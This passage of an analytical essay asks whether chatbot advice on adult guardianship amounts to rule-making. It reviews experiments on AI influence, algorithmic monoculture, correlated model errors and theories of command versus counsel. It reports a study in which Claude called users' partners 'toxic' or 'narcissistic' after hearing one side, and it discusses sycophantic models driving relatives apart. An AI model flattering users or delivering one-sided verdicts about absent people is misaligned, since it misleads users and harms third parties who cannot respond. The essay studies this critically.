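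That makes it harder to estimate a model's lean from test questions, including the guardianship test proposed in the last section. A model might recommend petitioning in 60 per cent of its answers to a bare description of the case, but in far fewer after a reluctant daughter has spent ten minutes explaining her doubts. The rate after such conversations is the one that matters to the parents.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by fixing the advice in advance. In spring 2024, 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each then saw one of two recommended portfolios, chosen at random, and could revise their own. GPT-4 Turbo had produced an aggressive portfolio and GPT-4o a conservative one from the same product information. Participants knew only that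 the recommendation came from an AI.

To measure the advice's influence, the researchers scored every portfolio on a scale where the conservative recommendation was 0 and the aggressive one was 1. The two groups' final portfolios were about 0.37 apart on average, so people's choices reflected roughly 37 per cent of the difference between the recommendations. About 81 per cent of participants revised their portfolios. Nearly all of them moved towards the recommendation, on average about halfway. Adding a short explanation of the advice made no detectable difference.

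Because the portfolios were randomly assigned, the participants' prior inclinations can't account for the gap. The British trial lacks this kind of evidence, which suggests that replacing one model with another can change what people do even when few of them follow either model completely. But filing a guardianship petition is a yes-or-no decision, so a daughter can't follow that advice halfway as she could with a recommended pension portfolio. Advice that moves her 37 per cent of the way towards guardianship might change nothing, or it might lead her to something in between, such as asking her mother to sign a power of attorney.

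### The hospital experiment

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a field test of design choices acting as a policy. During a month in the summer of 2025, a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, offered a medical chatbot to a random half of the patients who booked online with certain physicians. These patients could describe their symptoms to it before the appointment. The main comparison uses outcomes from the medical records of 11,666 completed visits to 117 physicians, each of whom could see patients with and without the offer.

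The chatbot warned about medicines far more often than about diagnostic tests. It added a warning 70 per cent of the time when it mentioned ordinary medicines, and about 90 per cent of the time for antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without caution in 94.5 per cent of cases. It usually brought these subjects up itself. Patients mentioned medication in 11 per cent of their messages, and the chatbot mentioned it in 59 per cent of its replies.

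Chen and colleagues attribute this lean to developers' fear of liability. A company might be sued over a drug its chatbot recommended, but patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. The researchers also sent the patients' opening messages to six widely used models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. All six recommended tests without caution in at least 92 per cent of mentions, while the rate for medicines ranged from 10 to 56 per cent. The researchers take this variation as a sign that the strength of the caution is a design choice, since the medical evidence is the same for every company. The motive is harder to establish than the lean, because doctors also have good reasons to test before they prescribe.

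Treatment shifted toward what the chatbot advised. Offering the chatbot reduced the share of visits ending in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87 per cent, and raised the share including a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23 per cent.

These are effects of *offering* the chatbot, and most patients ignored the offer. They used the chatbot before only 998 of the 5,828 visits for which they had access, or 17.1 per cent. The 4.6 points are thus an average over everyone who received the offer, including the 83 per cent on whom it presumably had no effect. If the whole change came from the patients who used the chatbot, the effect on them must have been larger in proportion:

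4.6 ÷ 0.171 ≈ 27 percentage points

The same division turns the 2.7-point rise in testing into about 16 points. A simpler comparison of users with non-users would have been misleading, because users were younger, more often male and more often new to the hospital, and such patients may receive fewer prescriptions anyway. Starting from the random offer avoids that problem, but the 27 points then apply only to patients who would take up such an offer.

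The 4.6-point figure is the relevant one for a hospital deciding whether to provide a chatbot. The 27-point figure is more relevant to Claim A, because the claim is about people who have already chosen to ask. It corresponds roughly to p × (a − b), the change per user in the earlier formula, and by that measure the influence was large.

It was also indirect. Patients cannot write prescriptions, so the advice could work only through what they asked for or objected to and how the physician responded. In a survey, the physicians said whether they found patients' outside medical knowledge helpful and whether patients should strictly follow their recommendations. Prescribing fell and testing rose mostly among physicians who welcomed patients' knowledge, and hardly at all among those who stressed their own authority.

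Similarly, the daughter can only ask for guardianship, and a court decides. The hospital results suggest that advice to someone without authority can still change a decision if the person making it is receptive. A judge who tests the evidence closely might block a chatbot's influence, as the stricter physicians did, while one who relies heavily on the family's account might let most of it through. The comparison is imperfect because a patient describes their own body to someone who can examine it, while the daughter describes her mother, who may be unable to contradict her.

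The chatbot did not change the physicians' general practice. Patients without it received the same care whether or not their physician also saw patients who had it, and the difference between the two groups of physicians disappeared when the experiment ended. The effect on patients may have lasted longer. Those offered the chatbot continued to have slightly more tests in the following months, though the reduction in prescriptions faded. In a survey that only 13 per cent of patients answered, those with access also reported less intention to follow their physician's advice, so one adviser's influence may weaken another's.

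The main weakness of the experiment, as a test of policy, is that it compared a chatbot with no chatbot, rather than a cautious chatbot with a bold one. Overprescribing is common in Chinese hospitals, and even a chatbot that favoured neither caution nor boldness might have reduced it by helping patients to describe their symptoms or question their treatment. Chen and colleagues observed real treatment without varying the advice, while Choi and colleagues varied the advice but used a hypothetical pension. An experiment that varied the advice and observed real treatment would show much more directly whether a company's design choices act on its users as a policy. Chen and colleagues also decline to say whether the patients were better off. Some may have avoided useless drugs, and others may have missed drugs they needed.

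### Changes of mind that last

A chatbot might also affect coercion without recommending it, by changing how people think about overriding others. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as the rule against harming people, and the other from what would have the best overall outcome. In the first experiment, 124 people each discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the versions. Some dilemmas involved a harmful act that would do more good than harm, and others involved a similar act that would not. The researchers compared each person's answers to the two kinds of dilemma to estimate separately how much that person cared about rules and about outcomes.

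Each group moved towards its chatbot's view. Immediately afterwards, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and by 0.98 in their attachment to outcomes. Two weeks later, with no further contact, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Much of the effect remained, although the researchers' description of the decay as slight seems to understate the drop in the first figure. Some of the lasting effect may have come from people remembering their earlier answers, since they answered the same 20 dilemmas each time.

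A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the change carried over to politics. After discussing the dilemmas, participants considered 11 new policies that their local government might adopt. Several were plainly coercive, including enforced quarantine, mandatory vaccination, compulsory organ donation and military service. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's attachment to rules, which was associated with less support for these four policies.

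The same pattern appeared for abortion freedom, legal prostitution and assisted dying, which would give people more freedom, so opposition to coercion does not explain it. Lyu and colleagues think that the chatbot made participants reluctant to endorse anything new that might breach a moral rule. The outcome-based chatbot also changed people's moral thinking, but had no comparable effect on their views of the policies. Both chatbots stuck to one kind of moral reasoning far more than an ordinary assistant does, and participants worked through 20 dilemmas in one sitting, which few users do.

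If weaker versions of this effect occur in ordinary use, they complicate the calculation in Claim A, because an experiment on a single conversation could miss part of the chatbot's influence. For example, a daughter's earlier conversations might already have made her more or less willing to override her mother. That change would then count towards b in the guardianship question, as if it were her own prior view.

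### Asking for a verdict

People who want a verdict from a chatbot are probably easier to influence than people who want a list of considerations. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) sorts personal questions to chatbots by this difference, using about 60,000 prompts from 2023 and 2024 and a smaller set from 2026. Someone who writes "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" is asking for a verdict, while someone who writes "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" is asking for help reaching one.

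When people wanted to understand someone's behaviour or judge whether something was right, over 90 per cent of their questions asked for a verdict. When they were choosing what to do, about 45 per cent did, and the rest asked for options or strategies. So the daughter might well ask for alternatives to guardianship, but if she asks whether her mother is still fit to live alone, she will probably want a verdict. That second question may matter more, because once she accepts that her mother isn't safe alone, she is already much closer to overriding her mother's wishes.

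Cheng and colleagues also analysed about 141,000 messages that 52 regular users donated from their chat histories, covering December 2022 to August 2026. The share of questions asking for a verdict rose steadily, and the users underestimated how often they asked for one. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent kind of request. Several were uncomfortable when they saw the results, and 19 said they planned to rely less on AI in this way. The sample is small, and the researchers selected people who already used chatbots for personal matters. The study also measured only requests, and a person may ask for a verdict and then ignore it.

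Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious cases among 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They rated each conversation for its potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In fewer than one conversation in 1,000, the user handed over value judgments to a severe degree. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion.

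In conversations where people left value judgments to Claude to at least a moderate degree, nearly all asked for moral verdicts and few pushed back. The most common subject was someone in the user's life. In some of the severe cases, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. Other users asked for complete messages to send to partners or relatives, and appeared to send them unchanged. If a daughter sent her mother an ultimatum this way, Claude would have both advised the threat and written it.

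Confirmed harm was rare, with evidence in 0.018 per cent of conversations that users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues regard this as a lower bound because it counts only people who came back and said so. Regret is an especially poor measure of coercion. A daughter who obtains an unnecessary guardianship over her mother may never regret it, and any regret her mother might have would go unrecorded because she isn't part of the conversation. The researchers also screened out users who showed malicious intent, so someone who openly wanted to control a relative out of spite would probably not appear in the data.

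### Advice to coerce someone else

None of these studies measured whether people follow advice to coerce another person. Participants were mostly deciding about their own health, careers, relationships or money, and would bear many of the consequences themselves. Advice to coerce might be easier to follow because someone else bears the worst consequences. It might also be harder because of guilt, the risk of a family quarrel, and the forms, fees and hearings that a petition involves. The donation experiment comes closest to a decision made at someone else's expense, because any money participants kept did not go to fighting malaria. The advice in that experiment had no detectable effect.

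The hospital's method could in principle fill this gap. Researchers could recruit people worried about an elderly parent, offer a chatbot to a random half of them, and check court filings a year later. But the study would have to be large. Suppose that using the chatbot raised the rate of petitioning from 7 to 12 per cent, and that 17 per cent of those offered it used it, as in Sichuan. The rate among everyone offered the chatbot would then rise by only 0.85 percentage points. To have a good chance of detecting that, the researchers would need about 15,000 people in each half.

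It is just as unclear whom people would have asked otherwise. In the Claude sample, 22 per cent of people seeking guidance mentioned having also turned to family, friends, professionals or other sources, and some said they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom users would have consulted instead. If the daughter would have asked a lawyer who also recommended a petition, the chatbot's advice added little. If she would have asked her brother, the chatbot may have replaced someone who knew their mother and would have objected. If she had nobody else to ask, she might never have thought of guardianship.

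## What changes when one adviser answers everyone?

Even if a lawyer and a chatbot gave exactly the same advice about guardianship, the results would differ because they advise different numbers of people. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100,000 people a year ask the chatbot and 50 ask the lawyer. With either adviser, 10 per cent of people petition after cautious advice and 14 per cent after encouragement.

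| Invented example | Chatbot, 100,000 askers | Lawyer, 50 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Expected petitions after cautious advice | 10,000 | 5 |
| Expected petitions after encouragement | 14,000 | 7 |
| Expected difference | 4,000 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of the difference | about 145 | about 3.2 |

The last row comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible total when people decide independently. If n people each petition with probability r, the probability of exactly k petitions is

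P(k) = [n! / (k! × (n − k)!)] × r^k × (1 − r)^(n − k)

The expected total is n × r. The standard deviation, which measures how much the total typically differs from that, is √(n × r × (1 − r)). For the chatbot, this is about 95 petitions in a cautious year and 110 in an encouraging one. The standard deviation of the difference between the two years is √(95² + 110²), or about 145 petitions.

Going from 50 people to 100,000 multiplies the expected difference by 2,000 but the standard deviation by only about 45. The chatbot's 4,000 extra petitions therefore far exceed chance variation, while the lawyer's two are fewer than her ordinary year-to-year variation. If she switched from caution to encouragement, there would be nearly a one-in-three chance of seeing no increase the following year. She would need about 20 years of each approach before she was likely to detect the effect in her own records.

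If the chatbot's maker knew how often families go to court with and without encouragement, it could foresee that encouragement would send thousands more to court, though not which ones. AI companies don't normally see court filings, but the maker could estimate both rates by giving random halves of its users different advice and following up with some of them. A lawyer with 50 clients would learn very little from the same experiment. Whether foreseeing the total makes the company more to blame is a separate question.

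In practice, people's choices are not fully independent. A news story about an abusive guardian might put off thousands of daughters at once. If any two people's decisions have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + (n − 1) × ρ). With an invented ρ of 0.001, the lawyer's figure barely changes, but the chatbot's rises tenfold to about 1,460. With a ρ of 0.01, it reaches about 4,600, and the company could no longer count on seeing the increase from one year to the next. But the news story would put families off regardless of the advice they had received, so comparing random halves of users in the same year would remove most of this noise.

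### One mistake, repeated

The difference in scale also affects mistakes. An adviser might think that someone diagnosed with dementia can't make any decisions, although capacity depends on the decision. Suppose that 10,000 advisers with ten clients each have an independent 20 per cent chance of making this mistake (the numbers are again invented). About 2,000 will make it, and the share of clients who get bad advice will almost always be between 19 and 21 per cent. A single model with the same 20 per cent chance of being wrong gives bad advice to all 100,000 people or to none of them. A mistake repeated across many cases because they share one source is called a correlated error.

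The expected number of people who get bad advice is 20,000 either way, but the standard deviation is 400 with separate advisers and 40,000 with one model. Each mother faces the same risk in both cases. The spread matters more to institutions, because a court that suddenly received several times its usual number of petitions would probably examine each one less carefully. But there is an 80 per cent chance that the single model makes no such mistake, which is practically impossible with 10,000 separate advisers.

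An adviser that is either right for everyone or wrong for everyone is an extreme case. A model that is wrong about dementia may advise well about strokes, and its answers vary even when the facts are the same. Suppose it could be wrong on 100 separate points, each relevant to a different 1 per cent of askers and each with an independent 20 per cent chance of error. The standard deviation of the share who get bad advice would then be 4 percentage points, down from 40 in the all-or-nothing case. So the more people's circumstances vary, the less the overall result depends on any single error, unless that error is general, such as siding with whoever asks.

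A single model is also easier to correct. If the company found the dementia mistake after three months and fixed it, 25,000 people would have received bad advice instead of 100,000, and every later answer would be better. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues similarly that discrimination in hiring may be easier to detect and remove when the outcomes depend on one algorithm's ranking. But separate advisers can also make mistakes easier to detect, because a client who hears opposite advice from two lawyers knows that one of them is wrong. Users of a single model may not get that warning. An update can also spread a new mistake as fast as it removes an old one, and the dementia fix would come too late for many of the mothers already under guardianship, because courts rarely restore lost rights.

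### Second opinions

A daughter thinking about guardianship would rarely have only one adviser. She might talk to her brother, her mother's doctor and a lawyer, and the court might send an evaluator. Suppose that each of these four has an independent 80 per cent chance of being right about whether her mother needs a guardian, another invented figure. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give a formula for how far to trust such a group when it is unanimous. If each of K advisers is right with probability c, their unanimous verdict is right with probability

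1 / (1 + ((1 − c) / c)^K)

If the four advisers judge independently and agree, the chance that they are right is 99.6 per cent. If all four repeat the same chatbot's answer, the chance is only the chatbot's own 80 per cent. The daughter sees four people agreeing in either case, so she can't tell from their verdicts which has happened.

Under the same model, good independent advisers will often disagree. With 20 advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will dissent from it about 61 per cent of the time. Disagreement among the daughter's advisers may therefore be a sign that they are thinking independently. If they all agree, there may be reason to check whether they got their view from the same source.

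Some evidence from medicine shows how easily this independence disappears, with models and clinicians each influencing the other. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial in which a model and a clinician both diagnosed patients. The model repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48 per cent of cases when it answered second, but in only 3 per cent when it answered first. In another trial the paper cites, physicians' accuracy fell by 14 to 18 percentage points when a model gave them incorrect recommendations, even though they had received 20 hours of training in AI literacy.

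Shared advice can still be good. *From Tool to Teammate*, the report of the first trial, found that clinicians scored 9.9 points higher with AI as a first opinion than with conventional resources, and 6.8 points higher with AI as a second opinion. An adviser like this could make the doctor, the lawyer and the evaluator more accurate while making their remaining mistakes more alike.

Whether the later adviser looks at anything new matters most. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) recommends treating a later reviewer's agreement as assurance only if that reviewer goes back to the source material and contributes something, such as new evidence or a challenge to an unsupported claim. By this standard, an evaluator who visits the mother and watches her sort her tablets provides a second opinion, even if she writes her report with the chatbot's help. A doctor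 who pastes the daughter's email into the chatbot does not provide one, and neither do four careful people who never use AI but all rely on the daughter's account.

Sharing an adviser may affect the relatives differently from the professionals. In *Family lawyers*, Groeneveld (2026) suspects that both parents in a custody dispute often ask ChatGPT about it. If the daughter and her brother did the same, a sycophantic model could drive them further apart, even though both relied on the same adviser.

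Courts have started to use these models too. LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reports that seven civil and probate attorneys at Riverside County's court have access to Learned Hand, which combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They mainly use it to draft research memos for judges. California's probate courts handle the state's version of adult guardianship, so a chatbot could in principle help write a petition and a related model could then help assess it. The court says it doesn't use the tool to draft tentative rulings, and the article describes no guardianship case. One Los Angeles judge, discussing possible use on claims of racial bias, feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis".

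### Algorithmic monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), the best-known theoretical work on shared advisers, is about hiring. It defines algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, one after the other in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires from a ranking whose best candidate is already gone. With its own evaluator, it would get a fresh assessment of everyone who remains.

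Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this fresh assessment can be worth more than the algorithm's extra accuracy. Under two fairly natural conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would choose whatever the other did. Yet both firms would do better on average if both kept their human evaluators. This can happen even if no unusual event makes the algorithm fail.

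Families don't compete for mothers as firms compete for candidates, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to guardianship. But something similar can happen when several people review one case. Suppose that a court follows the majority of a doctor, a lawyer and an evaluator, and that each has an independent 25 per cent chance of being wrong (also invented). The majority is then wrong with probability

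3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 15.6 per cent

A chatbot that is wrong only 20 per cent of the time would make each of the three reviewers more accurate. But if all three adopted its verdict, the court would be wrong 20 per cent of the time, compared with 15.6 per cent when they judge independently. The mother would be worse protected, even though each reviewer had made a sensible choice. A chatbot that was wrong less than 15.6 per cent of the time would protect her better than the independent reviewers, so this is an argument against shared advice only when the advice isn't accurate enough to make up for the lost independence.

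It also matters whether the errors fall on the same people. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied what they call outcome homogenization, in which the same person gets a bad result from every decision-maker. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. If a doctor and an evaluator each misjudge 20 per cent of mothers independently, they will both misjudge the same 4 per cent. If they always misjudge the same mothers, the figure is 20 per cent and the ratio is 5. If a model took a woman's blunt manner for confusion, everyone who relied on it could make the same mistake about her, including a court deciding years later whether to restore her rights.

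In experiments with credit and census data, Bommasani and colleagues generally found more homogenization when models were trained on the same examples than when they were trained on separate samples of similar data. In the credit data, the models' error rates were nearly identical either way, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the difference. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. On photographs of faces, separately trained models were more likely to fail the same people than models adapted from a shared one.

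Hedden and Raghavan (a co-author of the 2021 paper) have since argued that the worry about exclusion does not hold for hiring. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A shared algorithm may change which applicants miss out, but not how many. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models.

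This reply doesn't help much with guardianship. The number of guardianship orders isn't fixed, so appointing a guardian for one mother doesn't spare another. Hedden and Raghavan's own example of film awards is closer to guardianship, because every jury could choose the same actor, so a shared ranking would leave more actors without an award. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work because those fields are structured differently.

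More relevantly, Hedden and Raghavan reply that human evaluators make correlated errors too, as when hiring managers overrate attractive candidates. Doctors and court evaluators may likewise share assumptions about old age. They also reply that an algorithm can combine many independent assessments. In their hiring simulations, a shared algorithm that averaged every firm's estimates chose slightly better candidates than the firms did separately, while an ordinary shared algorithm chose somewhat worse ones than the firms did. A chatbot could likewise combine several independent assessments of the mother if somebody had already made them.

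### Several competing models

Competition between companies limits how far one mistake can spread, but a few models protect people much less than thousands of separate advisers would. If three equally popular chatbots each had an independent 20 per cent chance of making the dementia mistake, the standard deviation of the share of people who got bad advice would be 23 percentage points, compared with 40 for one chatbot and 0.4 for 10,000 separate advisers.

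The chatbots' mistakes may not be independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models agreed more often in their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The paper also simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas independent random choices would have left out only 0.3 per cent. This comparison may overstate the effect of shared errors, because some applicants may simply have been unsuited to the job.

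Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise a broader version of this objection, that two models may fail together just because a question is hard. When they allowed for difficulty in much of the same data, most of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own failures, so a question would look hard if every model had learned the same mistake about it from the same source. They acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is right.

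Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 real patient cases that doctors had picked as likely to mislead a model. All seven systems failed 11 of the cases. If they had failed independently at the same rates, all seven would have failed about six. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. A patient who got one of these wrong answers and sought a second opinion from another company's chatbot would probably have heard it again, whether the reason was shared training or the difficulty of the case.

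The reason models make the same mistakes matters when deciding whether to ask a person instead, since a doctor might fail on the same hard cases. The researchers had no group of physicians for comparison. Amoei and colleagues cite a study of 2,133 written cases in which physicians' errors differed from models' errors more than the models' errors differed from one another. That makes a doctor a better check on a chatbot than a second chatbot, provided the doctor hasn't already adopted the chatbot's answer. Amoei and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's.

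## When does widely followed advice count as a rule?

A legislature could also send 4,000 more families a year to court by requiring adult children to petition for guardianship whenever a doctor diagnoses a parent with dementia. The courts would have the same extra work as they did when the chatbot switched from caution to encouragement, and a mother facing a hearing might not care what had caused it. But the law would require her daughter to petition even if she thought it unwise, and the state could penalise her for refusing, whereas she is free to ignore the chatbot's opinion.

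The fourth premise of Claim A compares a widely consulted adviser with a rule-maker, so the claim depends on advice and rules being alike in some way that matters. Philosophers have long argued about what separates the two. Courts have had to settle a more practical version of the question by deciding when an official suggestion or a computer-generated score has become binding in effect.

### Command and counsel

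Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that whether "do this" is a command or advice depends on who is speaking, to whom and on what occasion. He defined a command as an instruction the hearer is expected to follow only because the speaker wills it, and counsel as one the speaker justifies by its benefit to the hearer. A person can be obliged to obey a command, for example after promising obedience, but not to follow counsel, because "the hurt of not following it is his own". Hobbes thought that counsel turns into a command if the hearer promises to follow it.

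By this test, a chatbot that says "you should petition" and cites the heart tablets and the gas as reasons is giving counsel. The test fits imperfectly because Hobbes had only an adviser and a listener in mind, while guardianship also involves the mother. If the daughter ignores good advice to petition, her mother may get hurt, and if she follows bad advice, her mother loses her rights. So Hobbes's reason for saying that counsel can't oblige doesn't apply to advice about someone else. His conclusion probably does, since the chatbot has no right to the daughter's obedience in either case.

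Hobbes also described exhortation, which is counsel pressed with passion and rhetoric. He thought it belonged only in speeches to a multitude, because a single listener can interrupt and examine the speaker's reasons. A chatbot avoids this danger of oratory because it speaks to its many users one at a time, and any of them can interrupt. But its advice may still be corrupted by its maker's interests. Hobbes said that advisers who exhort when they should counsel are corrupt, "bribed by their own interest", and his first condition for a good counsellor was that their interests not conflict with those of the person they advise. A company that trained its model to please users so that they kept coming back might fail that condition, even if the model's tone were gentle.

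*Commands and Authoritative Legal Reasons* (H. L. A. Hart, 1982) develops Hobbes's definition of a command into a theory of legal reasons. Hart argued that a commander intends the hearer to treat the command as a reason to act that replaces their own deliberation about the merits. He called such reasons peremptory. He also called them content-independent, because a commander can issue many different orders and intends each to be a reason for action whatever it requires. An order is still a command if the intention fails, as when a soldier thinks it over and deserts.

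Joseph Raz similarly held that an obligation brings an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. A sergeant's order to clean a rifle gives a private a reason to clean it and also a reason to disregard his wish to sleep. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority*, such reasons typically exclude convenience and ordinary preference but not every objection, so the private might still refuse an order to shoot a prisoner.

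In Raz's view, as *Requiem for a Concept* (Moore, 2023) explains it, a threat gives a person a new and possibly weighty reason to act but leaves them free to weigh it against their other reasons. A mugger gives his victim an excellent reason to hand over a wallet, but no duty to do so. The ability to punish people therefore isn't enough to make someone a rule-maker in Raz's sense.

Raz was less settled about expert advice. He first held that a stock tip from a friend who knows the market well gives an exclusionary reason, so that one should defer to it and stop weighing the reasons oneself. Moore disagrees, and notes that Raz had apparently changed his mind by 2010. In Moore's example, a weather forecaster says it will rain. The reasons for and against a picnic are still the fresh air and the risk of getting wet, and the forecast changes only what one should believe about whether they apply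 today.

Moore's account seems right for much of what the daughter wants to know. If she asks whether her mother can live alone safely, the answer works like a forecast. She may stop thinking once she has it, as the few Claude users who handed over their value judgements to a severe degree seem to have done, but then she has chosen to treat an opinion as an order. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same distinction about experts, who don't claim that anyone must obey them and need not even claim a right to be believed.

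Raz's normal justification thesis, reprinted in *Can Raz's Pre-Emption Thesis Survive under a Dworkinian Theory of Law* (*Isonomía*, 2021), might give a chatbot authority anyway. Under this thesis, the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting the first person's directives as binding than by working things out herself. Suppose a chatbot judged 80 in 100 guardianship cases correctly and families on their own judged 65 correctly. Families who deferred to the chatbot would get 15 more cases right in every 100, so the thesis appears to give it authority over them even though nobody appointed it.

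It would still be an odd sort of authority. Raz argues in *The Problem of Authority* that "subjecting one's will to that of another" needs justifying, and an adviser who only offers suggestions doesn't ask for that. He also required that acting on the right reasons be more important than deciding for oneself, which may not be true when a daughter is deciding whether to take her mother to court. In any case, the thesis could give the chatbot authority only over the daughter, because her mother has neither received nor accepted directives from it.

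### Power without commands

Everything so far concerns people who tell other people what to do, but much of software's power works differently. Lazar (2024) argues in *Lecture I* that political philosophy has largely ignored this kind of power. He defines power roughly as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs and desires. Extrinsic power sets limits on people's relationships from outside. Laws mostly work this way, and people can break them if they risk punishment. Intermediary power is part of the relationship itself. A messaging app, for example, determines what its users can do to each other through it, and they can't break its rules unless the designers have left them a way.

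Go-betweens have always had some of this power. Lazar's example is Iago in *Othello*, who ruins a marriage by controlling what a husband believes about his wife. Language and law also have it, on a far larger scale, but nobody can rewrite a language at will. Lazar thinks software is new because it combines the reach of a language with the deliberate control of a go-between. One executive can change what billions of people see in a news feed, and a developer who retrains a model has similar control over its advice.

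Lazar imagines a virtual world, Pre-Emptopolis, to show that rule-makers don't need commands. Its designers have removed every option they disapprove of, so nobody can hit anyone or steal anything. The designers issue no orders and threaten no penalties, because disobedience is impossible. Yet it still makes sense to ask what gives them the right to decide which actions are possible. Lazar concludes that authority concerns who may govern, not just who may coerce. He defines governing as settling on, implementing and, if necessary, enforcing the norms that make up an institution or community.

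He adds that models like Claude and ChatGPT "govern their users", since they determine, within limits set by their makers, what people may use them for. This describes refusals well. If a chatbot refuses to tell a mother how to get around her guardianship order, she loses an option within that product because of a norm she had no part in making. It also describes some messages that people send through a model. When a daughter has Claude write an ultimatum and forwards it unchanged, the model has shaped what she says to someone else.

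Advice fits Lazar's account less well, because he expressly leaves out systems that only help people make decisions elsewhere, such as the statistical tools that judges consult about bail, or models that flag a child as at risk of abuse and prompt a visit from care workers. A chatbot that tells the daughter to petition looks much more like these than like a messaging app. It has power in Lazar's broad sense, because it shapes her beliefs, but shaping beliefs isn't yet governing. The boundary is blurry, though, because he also lists ChatGPT among the intermediaries and counts learning about the world through it as an example of their power. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power* quotes his remark that "never before have so many people been subject to so much private authority", but "influence" seems a better word than "authority" for advice that people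 can ignore.

Lazar says that law has two accidental virtues, publicity and resistibility, which other forms of influence can lack. Legislators have to publish a rule so that people can follow it, and publication also lets people criticise it. People can also protest against the rule by breaking it. Chatbot advice is resistible, since a user can always ignore it, but it isn't public in the way a law is. Anthropic publishes its constitution for Claude, but neither the daughter nor her mother can look up how often Claude recommends guardianship, and Anthropic may not know either.

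### Five marks of a rule

These accounts suggest five features that distinguish a rule from advice. A rule covers a class of people, they can predict how it will apply to their case, its maker claims that they are obliged to follow it, they face a penalty if they don't, and refusing is difficult in practice. Some rules lack one or more of these features. For example, a country's highest court has a duty to apply the law even though nobody will punish it for failing to. This was one of Hart's arguments against defining duties by their penalties.

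Chatbot advice has general effects because the same trained tendencies shape every answer, but each answer concerns one user and one mother rather than a class of people. A company does issue a general directive when it instructs its model to raise less restrictive options before guardianship, since that instruction covers every conversation on the subject. The instruction is a rule for the model, which still only advises families.

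A company with good data could forecast the total number of petitions quite closely, but a daughter may be unable to predict her own verdict, because another daughter in identical circumstances may get the opposite one. A rule can settle what people do only if they know what it requires of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Richard Friedman's argument that they must be able to find this out without first judging whether the requirement is a good one; otherwise an authoritative statement is no different from advice. A daughter who receives a page of considerations can't find a requirement in it. If she receives a verdict, she can easily identify it, but she still has to decide whether it is worth following.

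A chatbot doesn't normally claim that users are obliged to do what it recommends, but it would if it wrongly told the daughter that the law requires her to petition now that she knows about the gas. She might comply because she thinks she has no choice, so the answer would affect her much as a command would. But any sense of obligation would come from her respect for the law, which the chatbot had misreported, and would disappear once a lawyer corrected the mistake.

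Ignoring the advice doesn't bring a penalty either. A company can suspend users who break its terms, but those terms don't require anyone to take the model's advice about their relatives. If the daughter does nothing and there is a fire, the fire is a consequence rather than a penalty, even if the chatbot predicted it.

It is also easier for a user to refuse a chatbot's advice than to refuse an employer or a tax office. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may have nobody else to ask, but she can still do the opposite of what the chatbot recommends. The mother, by contrast, can't refuse a guardianship order. But she is bound by the order rather than by the advice, and the judge could have denied the petition.

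By these criteria, chatbot advice is more like a market price than a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a competitive market isn't a legal system, even though people adjust their behaviour to prices and a kind of social order results. But courts have sometimes found that something labelled "advice" was in fact a rule.

### Guidance that binds in practice

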